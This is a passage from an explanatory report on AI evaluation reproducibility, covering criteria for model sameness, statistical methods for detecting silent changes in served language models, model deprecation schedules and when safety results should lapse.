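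The released version of Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Decoder reports that even the experimental version dropped from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style, such as length and formatting.

AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the leaderboard. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was a variant customized to human preferences, and changed its policies. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, in The Verge Today, includes both statements. Meta had disclosed the variant in half a sentence, without indicating how differently the released model would rank. Outsiders couldn't check the second-place ranking by downloading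 the weights, because those were for the released model.

### Three ways to define sameness

**Identical weights** are the easiest criterion to check for anyone who has the file. A hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, will almost certainly differ if a single weight has changed, so nobody has to judge how much difference is too much. This criterion also holds constant the part of the model that cost the most to make. In 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton cited identical weights in denying that Claude had drifted. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that the files were "exactly the same as at launch", and Clinton added that the software and the temperature hadn't changed either.

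Anthropic now promises less than it did in 2025, when it told customers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms and did not change. By November 2026, it was telling customers who notice unexpected differences in a previously stable model that an update to the serving infrastructure is "the most likely cause". Identical weights can't be enough for replication if the company that holds them expects behaviour to change while the weights stay the same. GLM-4.6 and the Fable and Mythos pair show how large the differences can be.

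Identical weights can also be too strict a criterion. A lightly quantized copy has a different hash but may give the same scores.

**The same distribution of outputs.** On this view, two systems are the same if they give every possible answer to every request with the same probability, whatever goes on inside them. Suppose the first system gives answer a to a request with probability P(a), and the second gives it with probability Q(a). The usual measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

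d = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of answers. The answers that a grader accepts are one such set, so the two pass rates on a question can't differ by more than d. For a whole benchmark, the expected scores can't differ by more than the average d of its questions.

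For the question about Australia's capital, the probabilities were about 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, and 78%, 19% and 2% at 0.5. This gives a d of 18 points, which is also the difference in how often the model is right. If d is zero for every request, the two systems have the same expected score on every possible test, including safety tests that nobody has written yet. The criterion also appeals to outsiders because it doesn't depend on secrets such as weights or filters.

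Outsiders can compare models only on the requests they send. A tester who tried cooking and algebra would probably find no difference between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An important change can also produce only a small d. If harmful answers rise from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, that alone adds only 0.001 to d, but harmful answers are now eleven times as common. A large d can be harmless, because an update that removes emojis changes the text of many answers but may not change any mathematics scores.

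**Sameness relative to the claim.** The newsletter tairc, in *Version Drift*, argues that the thing being tested is a whole configuration, which includes the instructions, tools and filters as well as the model. An old result can still be used if the configuration is the same, or if there is evidence that any change is immaterial to the use that was tested. Two systems can then be the same for one claim and different for another:

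| Claim | What has to match | What can differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 turns Firefox crashes into working attacks in 98% of attempts | Weights, safeguards switched off, test set-up | The system prompt of claude.ai |
| Fable 5.1 gives customers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 | Filters, routing, the model that answers blocked requests | Fable's own skill at hacking, as long as the filters hold |
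| o3 solves 75.7% of the ARC-AGI set | Model version, computing power per puzzle | Support for images, since the earlier version worked from text |
| Maverick ranks second on LMArena | The version tuned for conversation, the voting rules | The host, if it delivers answers intact |

This criterion fits the cases best and explains why Fable and Mythos can share a coding score but not a cyber score. The second row also shows that a safety claim can become false without any change to the weights, for example if Anthropic relaxed a filter.

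If two versions count as the same model whenever their differences don't matter to the claim, somebody has to decide which differences matter, often before anyone has measured them, and that person may have an interest in the answer. Meta cited a chat variant's score as evidence of Maverick's value, in effect treating the two versions as the same for that claim, but LMArena's ranking of the released version suggests they weren't. Many researchers would also have expected the host to make little difference to GLM-4.6.

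Sameness relative to the claim is still the best of the three criteria for replication, provided the replicator starts by assuming that every layer has to match. Anyone who wants to exempt a layer should give the reason before seeing the new score, and preferably test that reason. Otherwise a developer could call a difference irrelevant when the replication succeeds and decisive when it fails.

### Levels of snapshot identity

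Zhu and Zhang propose that anyone who publishes a test should report how certain they are about which model they tested, along with settings such as the temperature. They define three levels of certainty.

At level 0, the tester knows only the model's name and can make claims only about how the service behaved during the test. At level 1, the provider has tied the name to a fixed snapshot or deployment, so the weights are fixed, but the answers can still vary. At level 2, testers run the model themselves, with a recorded hash of the weights, batch-invariant software, and a fixed hardware type and software version. The test on their own server showed that even this doesn't guarantee identical answers.

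Zhu and Zhang think that most careful testers feel safe at level 1. Their evidence against this comes partly from Anthropic's documentation and partly from the "system fingerprint", a code that some providers return with each answer to identify the system behind it. DeepSeek returned one constant code that gave the software build, the quantization and a date, but about one ranking in eight changed when they repeated a request. OpenAI returned 19 different codes in one day of tests. Pairs of answers with the same code agreed 85.4% of the time, and pairs with different codes 88.4%, so the code didn't help predict whether an answer would repeat. Mistral and Qwen returned no code at all.

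They place both of their own campaigns at level 0, even though the second used a dated model name, apparently because the provider returned nothing that could confirm which model was behind the name.

The levels are useful as a minimum record, but a higher level isn't always better. A self-hosted copy has none of the filters, routing or system prompt of a commercial product, so a level 2 test would be the wrong way to check how Fable responds to customers. Outsiders also can't reach level 2 for closed models.

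Testers also can't rely on the documentation to learn which settings applied. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a service behaved differently from its documentation. In one, the service exceeded the limit on answer length 39-fold because a reasoning mode was on by default. Another provider refused a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6. They recommend trying each setting on each model before a test and saving the model name that the service returns with every answer, since that may be the only record if an alias starts pointing to a different model during the test.

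## Detecting whether a served model has changed

A provider can change the system behind a model name and keep the name, so recording the name doesn't show whether the model has changed. An outsider can still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Every method for doing this needs either answers collected before the change or a copy of the original weights that can still produce them.

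### Running the same benchmark again

The simplest method is to give the service the same test on two dates and compare the scores. Suppose a model scored 70% in March and may since have fallen to 65%. A single answer has a variance of 0.21 at 70% and 0.2275 at 65%. As with the run counts for agents, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors wide for the tester to detect it 80% of the time at the 5% level, which gives

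n = 2.8² × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

answers on each date. A fall of one point would take about 33,000. These numbers assume new questions on each date. With the same questions the tester needs fewer answers, about half as many if half of the variance comes from differences in difficulty.

Frequent checks soon become expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that ran a small benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

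A changed score also doesn't show what changed in the model. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, and in their first draft its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from about 98% to about 2%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's default answer and hardly measured its ability. When Chen's group added composite numbers, the gap narrowed, with the March version scoring 84% and the June version 51%. The comparison is also weak evidence that providers change models without notice because, as Chauvin and colleagues note, the two versions were explicitly different.

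Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, repeated one test on OpenAI's models over 18 months. The models had to predict a material's bandgap (a property that affects how it conducts electricity) from its chemical formula. The largest deviation from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to an update on 20 November 2024, which shifted the results within a day. They call the update undocumented but cite OpenAI for it, so it may have been an announced new version. The smaller deviations are harder to interpret. A fine-tuned GPT model (one given further training on the task) varied by 13%, and the paper leaves open whether changes at OpenAI or ordinary randomness caused this.

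A model's score can change because the grader has changed, even if the model hasn't. The Perspective API is a commercial service that rates how toxic a text is, and HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, used it to rank 37 language models. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the service to rescore the same stored texts in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The main toxicity score changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes of rank, since a model that moves displaces others. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose the furthest, from 35th place to 23rd. They recommend keeping a fixed control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins the ranking. If the control scores change, the grader has changed and the old results need rescoring too.

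### Comparing samples of text

A model can change a lot while its score stays the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore compare the generated text in *Model Equality Testing*. They send the model 25 prompts, each asking it to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collect about ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. They do the same with a reference, which can be a copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

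The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two samples is

average similarity within the first + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose two answers from March share 12 of their 50 tokens on average, as do two answers from October, but an answer from March and one from October share only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, and it would be about 0 if the model hadn't changed. To find out how often chance alone would produce a distance this large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recomputes the distance each time. If 1% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

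In simulations with known changes, such as quantization, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change. It was poor at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected nearly every replacement of one model by another, but only about three-quarters of those between closely related models, such as two sizes of Llama 3.1. It also detected fine-tuning on programming data more than half the time, even though the prompts covered other subjects. Training on one subject evidently changes a model's answers on others, so a general-purpose test for changes is possible.

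In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's services failed. On the Wikipedia task, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. Gao's coauthor Liang is one of the company's founders, but the paper states that nobody shared the results with the company before publication.

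A model can fail the test without having become worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs produced very different text but had similar accuracy, often because both got almost everything wrong in different ways.

### Tracking token probabilities

Output text gives a tester little information about a model's probabilities, because it shows only the token that was sampled. Some providers also return the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. In log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send the model a single letter, "x", request one token of output, and record these log probabilities.

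Log probabilities vary from request to request for the same reasons that answers differ at temperature zero, so the tester averages each token's log probability over the old requests and over the new ones, then takes the difference. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all tokens. With two tokens, if one average has moved from −0.69 to −0.75 and the other from −0.70 to −0.66, the statistic is (0.06 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.05. Again, shuffling the requests between the two groups shows how often chance would produce a statistic at least this large.

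To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues altered small open models by known amounts, for instance by fine-tuning them on 1 to 512 conversations. They rated each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method has an AUC of 1.

| Method | Requests per hour | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices | AUC |
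| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 100 | $332 | 0.88 |
| Gao and colleagues' text comparison | 25 | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The AUCs are for tests that compare ten rounds of such requests from each version. Log-probability tracking could often detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, but LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning, was hard to detect with all three methods.

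Chauvin and colleagues then tested 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. At a 5% significance level, hourly tests would raise about 440 false alarms a year for each service, so they reported a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes in the equivalent of 43 years of observation, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate was 2.2 for Fireworks and zero for OpenAI's 19 services. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable.

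Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. In the summer of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers about those they had found by then. Fireworks and xAI didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the changes looks trivial. On a service run by Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means that only the software that turns tokens into text had changed.

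### Inputs on the border between two answers

Most services don't return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It uses the near ties between likely next tokens that also make answers hard to repeat.

Suppose two tokens have the same score, so the model picks each half the time, and a small update raises one of the scores by 0.01. By the sampling formula, the ratio of their probabilities becomes exp(0.01 / T), where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model now picks the favoured token 50.25% of the time, and a tester would need about 630,000 answers from each version to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, so the model picks that token almost every time. Chauvin and colleagues call an input with such a tie a border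 input, and at low temperatures it is very sensitive to small changes in the model. An input with one clearly top-scoring token is useless there, because the model almost always picks that token both before and after a small change.

Exact ties for the most likely token should almost never happen, but rounding and nondeterminism make them fairly easy to find. The tester sends up to a few thousand one-token inputs at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those whose first token varies, called border inputs. This worked on 78% of 131 commercial services. The tester samples each of five border inputs 50 times as a baseline, and later sends each one three more times to check for a change.

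A single border input would give many false alarms. If two tokens are tied, three new answers will all be the same by chance one time in four, which looks just like a broken tie. The chance that this happens to all five inputs at once is about one in a thousand. On live services, Chauvin and colleagues also counted a change only if their distance measure had stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then stayed above it for at least four days.

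Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found eight changes. One is independently confirmed by Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected the name "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. A program that still requested the old name would have received answers from the new model. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on a similar set of altered models.

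B3IT works best at a temperature of exactly zero, but many services behave differently at zero than at temperatures just above it. Chauvin reports this difference in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, his summary of both methods, and can't explain it. Providers may handle zero with separate code, in which case a check at zero would partly test software that most customers never use.

### Checking an output against a trusted copy

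These tests can show that something has changed but can't identify which model wrote a given answer. Someone who has the weights and the provider's seed can learn more with the trusted-copy method of Karvonen and colleagues. The informative tokens are the few where the copy's choice differs from the provider's. The method adds the same random numbers to both tokens' scores and measures how far the copy's choice scores above the provider's. Rounding errors typically cause small gaps, while a different model or setting causes larger ones.

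Averaged over enough tokens, the score separates dishonest or faulty service from ordinary noise. Quantization to 4 bits was detectable within about 300 tokens. Storing some intermediate results with 8 bits is a subtler way for the server to save memory, and detecting it took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The hardest case was a mixture-of-experts model running on one type of GPU and checked on another, where the simplest version of the score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

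The seed makes cheating difficult. Without it, a tester can only check how probable the provider's text is under the trusted model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by quantizing a model and then adjusting the temperature until the average probability looked right. Some other schemes have the provider send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each answer, but a provider could write any text and compute a valid record for it afterwards. Cryptographic proofs are stronger but far too slow. By one estimate, proving a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

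Running the check at temperature zero, without a seed, catches honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could pass it by serving the proper model only at that temperature.

### Faults that developers found late

Developers have also missed changes in their own services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation. Karvonen and colleagues note that one bug kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

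At its peak, the problem affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being affected, a tester who sent three would have seen nothing unusual 59% of the time. An intermittent fault like this can be harder to catch than a small change that affects every request.

In the spring of 2026, three changes caused problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March to make the agent faster, and reversed this on 7 April after users complained. A bug in how the software stored earlier work lasted from 26 March to 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make the agent less wordy, which harmed its programming, and removed it four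 days later. Anthropic says its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), this was partly because staff were using different builds from customers, the storage bug appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. If that means a fall from 70% to 67%, detecting it with new questions would take nearly 3,800 answers from each version.

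None of the cheap tests would have helped an outsider here, because the API was unaffected. A letter "x" sent to the API doesn't pass through Claude Code's system prompt and has no earlier session to go stale. A user's own records did show the change. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool uses, and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ says that her findings fit the symptoms Anthropic described, though Anthropic's account doesn't verify all her findings. Such records are imperfect evidence, since the work itself may change over the same weeks, but they cover what the user cares about.

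System prompts can also change without the developer's approval. Chauvin and colleagues count three times in 2025 when a modified prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Whether a detected change matters

Before looking for a change between two dates, a tester has to know how much the service's output varies within one day. In Zhu and Zhang's audit, about one ranking in five changed within a day, so only a lasting drop well below an 80% match would have pointed to a real change.

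A served model can change in ways that don't matter to a claim about it. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would hardly move a benchmark score. It also can't distinguish a new version of the model from a new type of GPU. If tracking flags a change in model M after the developer has reported 62% on benchmark B, the sensible response is to run the benchmark again and judge the new score against a margin chosen in advance. Tracking only helps the tester decide when a rerun is worth the expense.

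A test that finds no change is less reassuring than it seems, particularly for safety claims. A filter that blocks questions about viruses will probably never react to the prompt "x", so the provider could remove the filter without changing the test results. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a test of the first token can miss a setting that makes answers shorter. Someone who relies on a refusal rate should include the relevant harmful requests in the comparison, which means collecting longer answers and paying more for them.

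### Tests that a provider can block

| Test | What it needs | What makes it impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated benchmark, text comparison | Ordinary access to the service | Withdrawal of the model |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | Hiding them |
| B3IT | A temperature at or near zero and a visible first token | Fixing the temperature higher, or hiding the model's reasoning |
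| Trusted copy | The weights, and a seed unless the temperature is zero | Keeping the weights private |

In Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 survey of OpenRouter, 164 of the 710 services that responded (23%) returned probabilities. Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold them, because researchers have used them to work out parts of a closed model, including one of its layers. Chauvin suggests that providers should return them at least for models with published weights and models behind the frontier, where theft isn't a threat, and always disclose changes.

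Smaller restrictions can also interfere with these tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive. B3IT failed on two of OpenAI's open models at Amazon because the service hid their reasoning, which included the first token. Anthropic asks users of Claude Fable 5.2 not to set the temperature, which would also rule out B3IT unless the default is near zero. If a closed model hides its probabilities and has a fixed temperature, outsiders can use only benchmarks and text comparison, which Chauvin and colleagues found cost at least a thousand times as much as tracking probabilities.

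## Retired models and how long a test result stays valid

Every method for detecting a change in a model requires the model to still be available. Providers regularly shut down old models to free computing power for new ones. Requests to a retired model fail, so nobody outside the company can replicate a test by collecting new answers. Anyone with the original answers and the scoring code can still reproduce the score. Testers can run the same benchmark on the successor, but the result applies only to the successor.

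Suppose model M solves 62% of benchmark B in March, an outside replication in November gets 53%, and the provider retires M in December. Retiring M doesn't make the March claim any less true, but nobody can run more tests to find out which result was wrong. The published answers might reveal a scoring error, but testing whether a difference between the two scaffolds caused the gap would take new runs of M.

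### Two studies and their vanishing models

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited one of his own studies. He had asked language models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, repeated each request a few times and compared the lists. The score for two lists is the number of items on both divided by the number on either, so identical lists score 1. He ranked eight models this way between 30 May and 11 June 2026, using one commercial service that hosts open models.

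On 17 August, Sarkar asked the service for every model the study named. Ten of the fifteen were no longer available, including four of the eight in the ranking. The service had retired three of them on 16 June, five days after his last measurement, and the other seven on 15 July.

MiniMax M2.1 came first with a score of 0.96, but on only 3 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B came second with 0.94 on 22 prompts. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, each kept its place only 68% of the time. Running M2.1 on more prompts is the obvious remedy, but the service no longer offers either model. An earlier version of the study also reported that the models of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar now suspects that his own software caused the failures, because it cut off any answer that took longer than 60 seconds. He withdrew the finding but couldn't confirm the cause because the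 models that failed had been retired.

Sarkar could still learn a lot from the 293 raw outputs he had stored, without getting new answers from any model. With only summary tables, he writes, "half this paper would be unfalsifiable". One analysis counted how often a model's results settled down after a few runs. The documentation defined "settled" as a relative tolerance, but the code used an absolute one, and the two definitions gave 80 and 50 cases out of 98. Sarkar also used the stored outputs to check whether the lists were correct, and found that the larger of two Mistral models was more consistent than the smaller one but less accurate.

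This study covers only one service, and others may keep models longer. Sarkar also overstates when he says that nobody can re-examine the retired models, because they are open models and anyone with the weights could run them elsewhere. But that would be a different served system, and results can vary a lot between hosts, as GLM-4.6's scores on 15 hosts showed.

In another case the researchers finished in time. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of a study in which models fix faulty Python programs after receiving feedback such as the output of a failed test. They ran 394 tasks with four kinds of feedback on two of the original five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 60.2% of the programs, compared with 60.8% in the original study, and GPT-4o fixed 55.6%, compared with 56.4%. Each model made 1,576 attempts, so chance alone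 gives each score a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points, and a successful replication should produce gaps this small.

Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the project, and Lalonde and colleagues ran all their experiments on it before the deprecation date. They couldn't replicate the part of the original study about several rounds of feedback, because the original authors hadn't published which 100 tasks they had picked at random. Even if the list were published now, that part could no longer be replicated on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

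The test can't be repeated exactly on the successor model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the recommended replacement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lalonde and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3, as in the original study, but Claude models from version 4.7 on return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature.

### How much notice providers give

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. An older copy of its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months. OpenAI sets different minimums for different kinds of model, and can shorten all of them for safety or compliance reasons. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives the earliest possible shutdown date for stable models, and Google promises two weeks' notice for previews. Amazon, which resells other companies' models through its Bedrock service, has its own schedule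 in AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: announced 5 June 2026, retired 5 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | o3: announced 11 June 2026, shutdown due 11 December 2026 |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: released 18 November 2025, shut down 9 March 2026 |
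| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | |

The o3 in the table is the released version that ARC Prize tested in April 2025. Once OpenAI shuts it down, outsiders won't be able to check either o3's scores.

The minimums don't always determine what a customer gets. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained that this came "without required notice". A model can also have more than one retirement date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, so people who had studied the chat product lost the model eleven months before those who had used the API (OpenAI, 2026).

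For replication, the time between a result's publication and the model's shutdown matters more than the notice period. The study that Lalonde and colleagues repeated appeared in April 2025, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October, so readers had about six months. Once AWS announces a model's retirement, new customers can't start using the model on Bedrock, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity. A researcher who first hears of a doubtful result during the notice period may therefore be unable to test it there.

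### Keeping the weights and serving them

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI companies. Under OpenAI's deprecation policy, developers may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but the policy contains no promise about weights.

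Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than serving the model. The largest model in Sarkar's study has 675 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.35 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To answer requests, a provider has to hold them in the fast memory of its processors. That would take at least 14 processors with 100 gigabytes each, which can't serve a newer model at the same time. Anthropic states that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

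Preserved weights help outsiders only if the company runs them again. Anthropic has done this for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat website and to API users who ask. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant API access liberally, but it makes no commitment to do the same for other models. It chose Opus 3 partly because users were fond of it and researchers found it interesting. A model that matters only because someone disputes one of its test results might not get the same treatment.

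### Whether to study only open models

One proposed way to avoid the problem is to use models whose weights anyone can download. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), a comment article in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, recommends that researchers who use language models as tools in psychology prioritize open models and standardize their reporting. A stricter rule would be to use only open models.

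The case for the strict rule is that a downloaded copy never expires. Its owner can check the file's hash, use the same software version and repeat the test in ten years. Researchers get this benefit only if they keep the file themselves. Sarkar used only open models but still lost access to two-thirds of them, because he relied on a company to run them.

Testing only open models would leave out the most consequential claims, which are about models that nobody can download. For example, no experiment on an open model can confirm or refute Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 turned Firefox crashes into working attacks in 98% of attempts. If independent researchers stopped testing closed models, the public would have to rely even more on developers' tests of their own products.

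Much of the disagreement can be resolved by considering the model's role in the study. A psychologist who uses a model to sort 10,000 diary entries by mood needs accurate sorting, and any good open model can do that. The strict rule makes sense there, and McLoughlin and colleagues' advice fits this kind of work well. If the study is about how a particular product behaves, switching to an open model changes the question, so researchers need some way to keep closed models testable.

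### Snapshots, custodians and archives

The most direct way to keep results on a retired model testable is for the provider to keep a frozen snapshot running for research. Researchers could then fully replicate any claim about the weights, but the provider would have to pay for the processors. The provider could save most of that expense by loading each old model for one week a year and running whatever tests outsiders had submitted. This would take about a fiftieth of the computing time, plus the work of keeping old weights compatible with new software. The filters, router and system prompt around the weights would probably have changed, so a frozen snapshot is better suited to checking capability scores than to checking how the old product treated harmful requests.

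Alternatively, a trusted third party, such as a government institute, could hold a copy of the weights. Anthropic's promise would end if the company did, but a custodian's copy would survive a bankruptcy or a change of policy. The custodian could also decide who tests the model, including people whose findings the developer might not welcome. If the developer published a hash of the weights at release, the custodian could confirm that it has the right file, although a hash can't prove that the developer ran its own tests on that file.

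The main drawback of giving a custodian a copy of the weights is the risk of theft. Someone who stole the weights of a model like Mythos 5.1 could run it without any safeguards, and every extra copy is another target. The custodian would need security as good as the developer's, as well as the hardware and serving software to run the model. For the most dangerous models, it would probably be safer to leave the weights with the developer and let the custodian supervise the tests there.

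Archived transcripts cost the least of these remedies because they are only text, and Sarkar's audit shows how much outsiders can do with them. Outsiders can recompute scores, apply a better grader and investigate new questions, but they can't try a different prompt or find out how often a rare failure would recur. Some transcripts contain working attacks or instructions for making weapons, so the developer can't publish them and someone has to store them confidentially.

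Since archives cost so little, there is no good reason to publish a score without one. It makes sense to reserve snapshots and custodians for claims that a release decision or a regulator relied on, because people will most want to check those after the model is gone.

### When a safety result should lapse

If Model M refused 99.7% of these requests in March, that will always be true. But the result supports the claim that Model M is safe to use for this purpose now only as long as circumstances are similar enough to those in March. The rules that governments and developers have written deal with claims about the present.

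The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most detailed list of triggers for updating a risk assessment. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models write a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop holding. They must update the report when they have reason to think that something has materially undermined it. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new uses, and serious incidents involving the model or a similar one. Better test methods can also require an update, even if the model is unchanged. If a deliberate change triggers the update, developers must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They must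 also send the regulator an update on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

Developers' own frameworks have used narrower triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys existing ones, such as releasing their weights. It covered small updates only if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since rewritten, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

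A compute threshold is easy to apply, and it makes sense if the worry is that a model has become more capable. But it would miss a safety claim that fails because the provider loosened a filter, since this takes no training. The Code would cover such a change, but it depends on the word "materially", and the developer is usually the first to judge what is material. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether two versions count as the same model, and in both cases part of the solution is for the developer to write down the triggers before anything changes.

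It should also set an end date, because outsiders often can't see the triggers. If changes come at random at the average rate Chauvin and colleagues found, a service has a 35% chance of changing at least once within six months. The chance is 67% at the rate they found for Fireworks, but they detected no changes at OpenAI. A fixed period that suits one provider may therefore be far too long for another. A provider that can show nothing has changed should get a longer period.

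A result with a stated period of validity could look like this, with invented numbers for model M:

| Part of the statement | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Result | 12 harmful answers to 4,000 single requests (0.3%) |
| System tested | The March snapshot of M on the public API, with the standard filters and system prompt |
| Dates of the test | 3 to 9 March 2026 |
| Claim it supports | The public service rarely answers a single harmful request |
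| Lapses at once if | The provider changes the weights, filters or system prompt, or somebody publishes a new way of getting past the filters |
| Lapses in any case on | 9 September 2026 |
| Can be renewed by | The provider's confirmation that none of the triggers has occurred, and a repeat test that rules out a doubling of the rate |

If the true rate is 0.3%, a repeat test of another 4,000 requests would produce about 12 harmful answers, but by chance the number would often fall anywhere between 6 and 19. That is too imprecise to rule out a doubling of the rate, so the tester would need several times as many requests in both the original test and the repeat.

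A capability result needs different triggers for retesting. If a developer reports that M can't carry out a certain cyberattack, a better scaffold or a larger budget could overturn that claim even if M stays the same. A looser filter wouldn't matter if the developer had tested M without filters.

A safety result can go out of date even if the model's weights stay frozen. Claude Opus 3 dates from March 2024, and people who request access to it today can use methods published since then for getting around a model's refusals. Its 2024 refusal rates would therefore be out of date even if every weight were unchanged.

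## How scaffolding, budget and scoring rules change a capability score

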